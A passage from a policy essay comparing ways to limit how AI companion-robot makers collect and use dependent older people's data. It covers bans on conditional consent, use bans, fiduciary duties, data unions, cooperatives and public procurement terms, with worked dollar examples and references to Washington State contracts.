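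How much a ban would help the woman in the example depends on where the value of the broad data comes from. Suppose sharing with business partners accounts for $60 of the $150 the data are worth to the provider, and $100 of the $250 they cost her. If the law banned the sharing, her gain would rise from $150 to $250. But the provider would still make $60 from the broad request, compared with $40 from the narrow one, so it would keep asking for the broad data. It would switch to the narrow request only if a ban removed more than $80 of the broad data's value. For an AI company, much of that value may come from training models, which bans on sale, advertising and insurance pricing don't affect.

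Of the five options, a complete ban leaves the least room for personal choice. Be My Eyes accepts that licensing its users' videos to AI companies may count as a sale. A ban could therefore stop a blind man from sharing his videos even if he wanted to help improve the software he relies on. Lawmakers could exempt work on accessibility, but many companies would then claim that their products improve accessibility in order to qualify.

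### A duty of loyalty

Any list of banned uses will miss some that nobody has thought of yet, but a general duty could cover them. Jack Balkin, a law professor at Yale, argued in *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016) that some online companies should owe their users duties like those of doctors and lawyers. Doctors and lawyers are fiduciaries, which means the law requires them to act in good faith for people who have to trust them. A patient tells a doctor private things because she needs help, and she can't easily check what the doctor does with them. Balkin thinks people are in much the same position with large online services.

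He proposes giving companies duties of care, confidentiality and loyalty that are lighter than a doctor's. A company could still make money from personal data, but not by manipulating or betraying the people who provided it. The proposal is also meant to address a constitutional problem. The First Amendment, which protects free speech, can make it hard for American lawmakers to restrict what companies do with information, but courts have long accepted such restrictions on professionals.

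Lina Khan and David Pozen replied in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019) that directors of American companies already owe loyalty to the corporation and its shareholders. If shareholders profit when users reveal more than is good for them, directors can't be loyal to both groups. Khan and Pozen also doubt the comparison with doctors, because a company that depends on advertising revenue has a built-in conflict with its users. They fear that a vague duty would leave the business model as it is and reduce the pressure on lawmakers to take stronger action, such as breaking up dominant companies.

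Balkin answered in *The Fiduciary Model of Privacy* (2020) that directors must obey the law even when breaking it would be profitable. A duty to users would limit what directors may do for shareholders, as pollution laws already do. He wants the duty to supplement competition law, not replace it. Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog addressed the vagueness in *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2021). They propose a general duty for companies not to act against the best interests of people who trust them, along with specific rules for common kinds of disloyalty.

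Balkin seems right about shareholders. The objection about business models is harder to answer, but it applies more to some care services than to others. A robot maker funded by subscriptions can be loyal to its users at fairly low cost, while one that depends on selling what its users say can't be loyal to them and stay in business.

In the example, the outcome depends on how strong the duty is. Balkin's lighter duty would probably allow the broad request if the provider explained it honestly. A duty to serve the woman's best interests would forbid it, because she could get the same care on narrow terms and be $210 a month better off. The narrow terms also cost her something, but a court might treat that as a reasonable fee, since even trustees may charge for their work.

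In 2018, American senators introduced the Data Care Act, a bill similar to Balkin's proposal, but it did not pass. India's 2023 data protection law calls companies "data fiduciaries" but gives them mostly ordinary data protection duties. The best evidence that fiduciary duties change behaviour comes from finance. In *Fiduciary Duty and the Market for Financial Advice*, Bhattacharya, Illanes and Padi compared sales of annuities, which provide a retirement income, in US states that do and don't impose a fiduciary duty on brokers. Customers' risk-adjusted returns were about a quarter of a percentage point higher where brokers had the duty. That gain is modest, and disloyalty is easier to detect in an investment return than in a conversation with a bereaved person.

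A duty of loyalty doesn't require the user to understand or negotiate anything, so it could work well for people with dementia, for whom guardians and trustees already act under similar duties. But such people are unlikely to notice a betrayal, let alone sue over it, so a regulator or ombudsman would need the power to act for them. The law would also have to put the user's interests above those of whoever pays. Intuition Robotics' developers concluded that ElliQ should do this, but users can't enforce an internal design decision.

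### Payment, data unions and cooperatives

The provider could pay the woman for her data. In *Radical Markets* (2018), Eric Posner and Glen Weyl propose treating data as labour. Unions would bargain over the price, because one person's data are worth too little for a company to negotiate over.

The provider could not profitably compensate her for the broad request. The data it adds to the narrow request cost her $210 a month and are worth only $80 to the provider. Even if the provider paid her the whole $80, she would gain $230, which is $130 less than on narrow terms. The narrow data cost her $40 and are worth $70 to the provider, so both would gain from a trade at any price in between.

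Poverty can hide this difference. Suppose she falls behind on her rent and would now hand over the extra data for $70 instead of $210. The provider could pay her $75 and claim that both had gained. She minds losing her privacy as much as before, but she needs the money more. A market like this would collect the most intimate data from the poorest people.

Regulators have faced this problem with World, formerly Worldcoin, which gave people cryptocurrency for having their irises scanned. In January 2025, Brazil's data protection authority stopped the company behind it from paying for scans, partly because the money could undermine vulnerable people's free consent. A few months later, Kenya's High Court ordered the project to delete biometric data it had collected there. Banning payment is not enough by itself, because if the provider in the example may still make the broad request, the woman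 gives up the same data for nothing. For some dependent people, cash could also count as income and put their Medicaid at risk.

A data union might get better terms by threatening a strike, but under all-or-nothing terms its members would have to give up the service to withhold their data. Each member would lose $150 a month and be left alone at home, while the provider would lose $120 per member. If members could withhold their data and keep the service, they would lose nothing and the provider would lose $150 per member. A union of dependent people would therefore have little power without a rule that stops providers from making the service conditional on data.

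Cooperatives try to share control as well as money. In MIDATA, a Swiss health data cooperative founded in 2015, members decide for themselves which research projects may use their data, and the cooperative owns the platform. It doesn't pay people for sharing, and any surplus goes back into the platform and research. Members of such a cooperative can also vote on general rules, such as whether insurers may ever receive anyone's data. A vote against would effectively ban that use, but the people affected would have chosen the ban. The EU's Data Governance Act of 2022 recognises data cooperatives and bars such intermediaries from using the data for their own purposes.

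A robot's users could join a cooperative only if they could take their data with them. Intuition Robotics tells users of its ElliQ robot that, where the law gives them the right, they may get the information they provided in a machine-readable form and transfer it elsewhere. But the company would keep a copy and could continue using it, so the cooperative would not change the original exchange. A cooperative could make its own robot, but it would have to raise about as much as the $60 million that Intuition Robotics spent.

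These arrangements work least well for people with impaired capacity, who may be unable to compare offers or vote. A son who makes decisions for his mother and also manages her money has an extra reason to accept a payment she wouldn't have wanted.

### Public care and data-free devices

Restoring the woman's home visits would change her position most, since she could then hold out for the narrow request. The visits and the narrow deal together would give her at least $360 a month, compared with $150 now. This is the only one of the five options that reduces her dependence, since the other four change what a provider may do with it. Its weaknesses are the cost and the shortage of carers.

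Some cheaper help also requires very little data. *Community First Choice (CFC)* (2025), a manual from Washington State's Department of Social and Health Services, lists what Medicaid case managers may buy for people living at home. Besides human carers, the programme covers an emergency button for people who are often alone. For someone who only needs reminding to take a pill, the manual suggests a talking reminder clock or a reminder bottle cap, neither of which requires data about the person's sleep.

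The manual also ties some data collection to need. The programme pays for a GPS tracker only if the person has a documented recent history of memory loss with wandering, or of getting lost in familiar places and being unable to seek help. It doesn't pay for video surveillance or recording of clients as assistive technology. These limits apply before anyone asks for consent, so they also protect people who would agree to whatever they were asked.

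An AI companion could have a mode that keeps the data it needs on the device and sends none to the company. This would also protect users if the company failed. In December 2024, Embodied, the American maker of the children's companion robot Moxie, ran out of money and warned families that the robots would stop working, because they relied on its servers.

Nesta suggests running old and new services side by side while people get used to the change, and having someone available to explain data sharing face to face. Both ideas are sensible, but Nesta recommends the conversations partly as a way to convince people to opt in. An explanation from someone who works for an agency that wants the data isn't independent advice.

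### Conditions in public contracts

A public agency that buys companion robots can write its own rules and enforce them by refusing to pay. Intuition Robotics tells eligible Medicaid recipients in Washington that its companion robot, ElliQ, is free to them, so the state has bargaining power that the recipients lack.

Washington State's standard contracts already limit secondary use of clients' information. Washington DSHS's *Adaptive Equipment and Technology* (2025), a sample contract for suppliers to the state's public long-term care insurance scheme, allows a supplier to use or sell clients' confidential information only for purposes directly connected with the service. Subcontractors must accept the same terms. The supplier must return or destroy the information when the state asks, and the state can inspect the supplier's records and end the contract immediately for a breach. Washington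 DSHS's *Medicaid Provider Application Form* contains a 2021 sample contract for assistive technology in general, with the same restriction on use. Intuition Robotics' own agreement with the state may differ from both.

The restriction does not apply to uses the law provides for, or to uses for which the person or their representative has given prior written consent. Neither sample makes consent invalid if the supplier refuses to serve people who withhold it. A provider might therefore make the broad request, collect a signature from a woman with no other help and argue that it had kept to the contract. It might also argue that it obtained her conversations under its own terms of use, not through its work for the state.

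Washington DSHS's *Policy 4.26 Assistive Technology* (2026), which covers people with developmental disabilities, requires case managers to discuss video, tracking and data storage before a client gets a device. If a device can record, provide video or track location, the care plan must state that the client has a right to refuse those capabilities. Yet the policy also describes managing such features as "the sole responsibility of the client". Someone with an intellectual disability may need help managing them, and a right to refuse is little use if the supplier offers the device only with all of them switched on.

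In South Korea, local governments have used state funding to give care robots, including a talking doll called Hyodol, to older people who live alone. The doll's maker, also called Hyodol, advertises more than 300 million "life log" records from older people for its AI healthcare business in *AI Healthcare & Smart Home*. The advertisement doesn't specify what users agreed to. The records may help the company care for them, but a government that helps pay for the robots is in a good position to ask for a say over the records.

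Paying the provider without setting conditions would not be enough. If a payer contributed $58 a month in the example, the provider would make $98 from the narrow request and $178 from the broad one, so it would still choose the broad one. An agency that wanted to prevent this could add a few terms to Washington's standard clause:

- Clients who refuse every secondary use get the same device and the same support.
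- Consent does not count if the supplier made the service depend on it.
- The contract overrides the supplier's terms of use and covers everything the device records.
- The supplier can't widen its data terms while the contract lasts.
- If the contract ends, clients can keep a basic version of the device that works without sending data to the supplier.

The term about widening addresses a real possibility, since Intuition Robotics reserves the right to change its privacy policy, and substantial changes take effect seven days after it gives notice.

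Ordinary purchasing advice won't produce such terms by itself. Open Contracting Partnership's *Buying AI* (2026) advises state agencies to ask each supplier who will own the data and whether the agency can keep them if it switches suppliers. This protects the agency from being locked into one supplier, but an agency that owns its clients' conversations may be tempted to use them, for example to cut someone's hours of care. Hinshaw & Culbertson's *Deploying AI Companions in Elder Care*, advice from an American law firm, warns that standard IT purchasing alone can't deal with the risks of these products.

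Contracts also don't cover people who buy a robot privately. Agencies with tight budgets may accept looser data terms in return for a discount, which would reduce their clients' privacy.

### How the options compare

| | Forbid conditionality | Ban some uses | Duty of loyalty | Share the gains | Improve the fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Reduces dependence** | No | No | No | No | Yes, if it adds other help |
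| **Limits excessive requests** | Yes, if refusing is free | Only for the listed uses | Yes, if the duty is strict | Payment doesn't; a union might | Yes, through other help or contract terms |
| **Keeps services available** | May need a fee or a payer | Usually, unless the banned use funds the service | Usually, where subscriptions fund the service | Yes | Yes, while public money lasts |
| **Respects her choices** | Yes | Least of the five | Mostly | Yes, unless poverty decides for her | Yes |
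| **Works with impaired capacity** | If secondary uses start switched off | Yes | Yes, if a regulator enforces it | Poorly | Yes |
| **Effect on the broad request** | She can refuse it and keep a service worth $400 | It survives unless the ban removes over $80 of its value | A strict duty replaces it with the narrow one | It survives; an $80 payment raises her gain to $230 | She refuses it if her visits return, or the contract rules it out |

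A ban on making care conditional on personal data works best when combined with public money. The ban lets the woman refuse without losing her companion, and the publicly funded subscription keeps the provider in business when she does. If a payer provided $58 a month and there were no secondary use of her data, she would gain $400 and the provider $28.

Payment becomes much less troubling once she can refuse and keep the service. The provider could offer her $55 a month for the narrow data, and each would gain another $15. It could not profitably buy the broad data, because sharing them costs her $250 and they are worth only $150 to the provider. The price she would accept no longer depends on whether anyone visits her, so the provider earns nothing extra from her isolation. Her poverty could still lower that price, which is a reason to limit payment to less intimate data.

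Neither the rule nor the money protects someone who agrees to things she doesn't understand. A short list of banned uses would help, starting with selling her data and using it to price insurance, which can harm her seriously and benefit her little. A duty of loyalty could cover conduct that is hard to define in advance, such as a robot using her affection for it to get her to switch on a setting.

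Some of these approaches work badly together. Payment on top of all-or-nothing terms gives a poor person a second reason to accept a bad deal. A ban on all data sales could close cooperatives that some people would prefer to a company, since a cooperative may depend on the fees it charges researchers for access. Lawmakers could exempt cooperatives whose members control what happens to the data, but they would have to ensure that a robot company couldn't qualify by giving its users a vote that has no effect.
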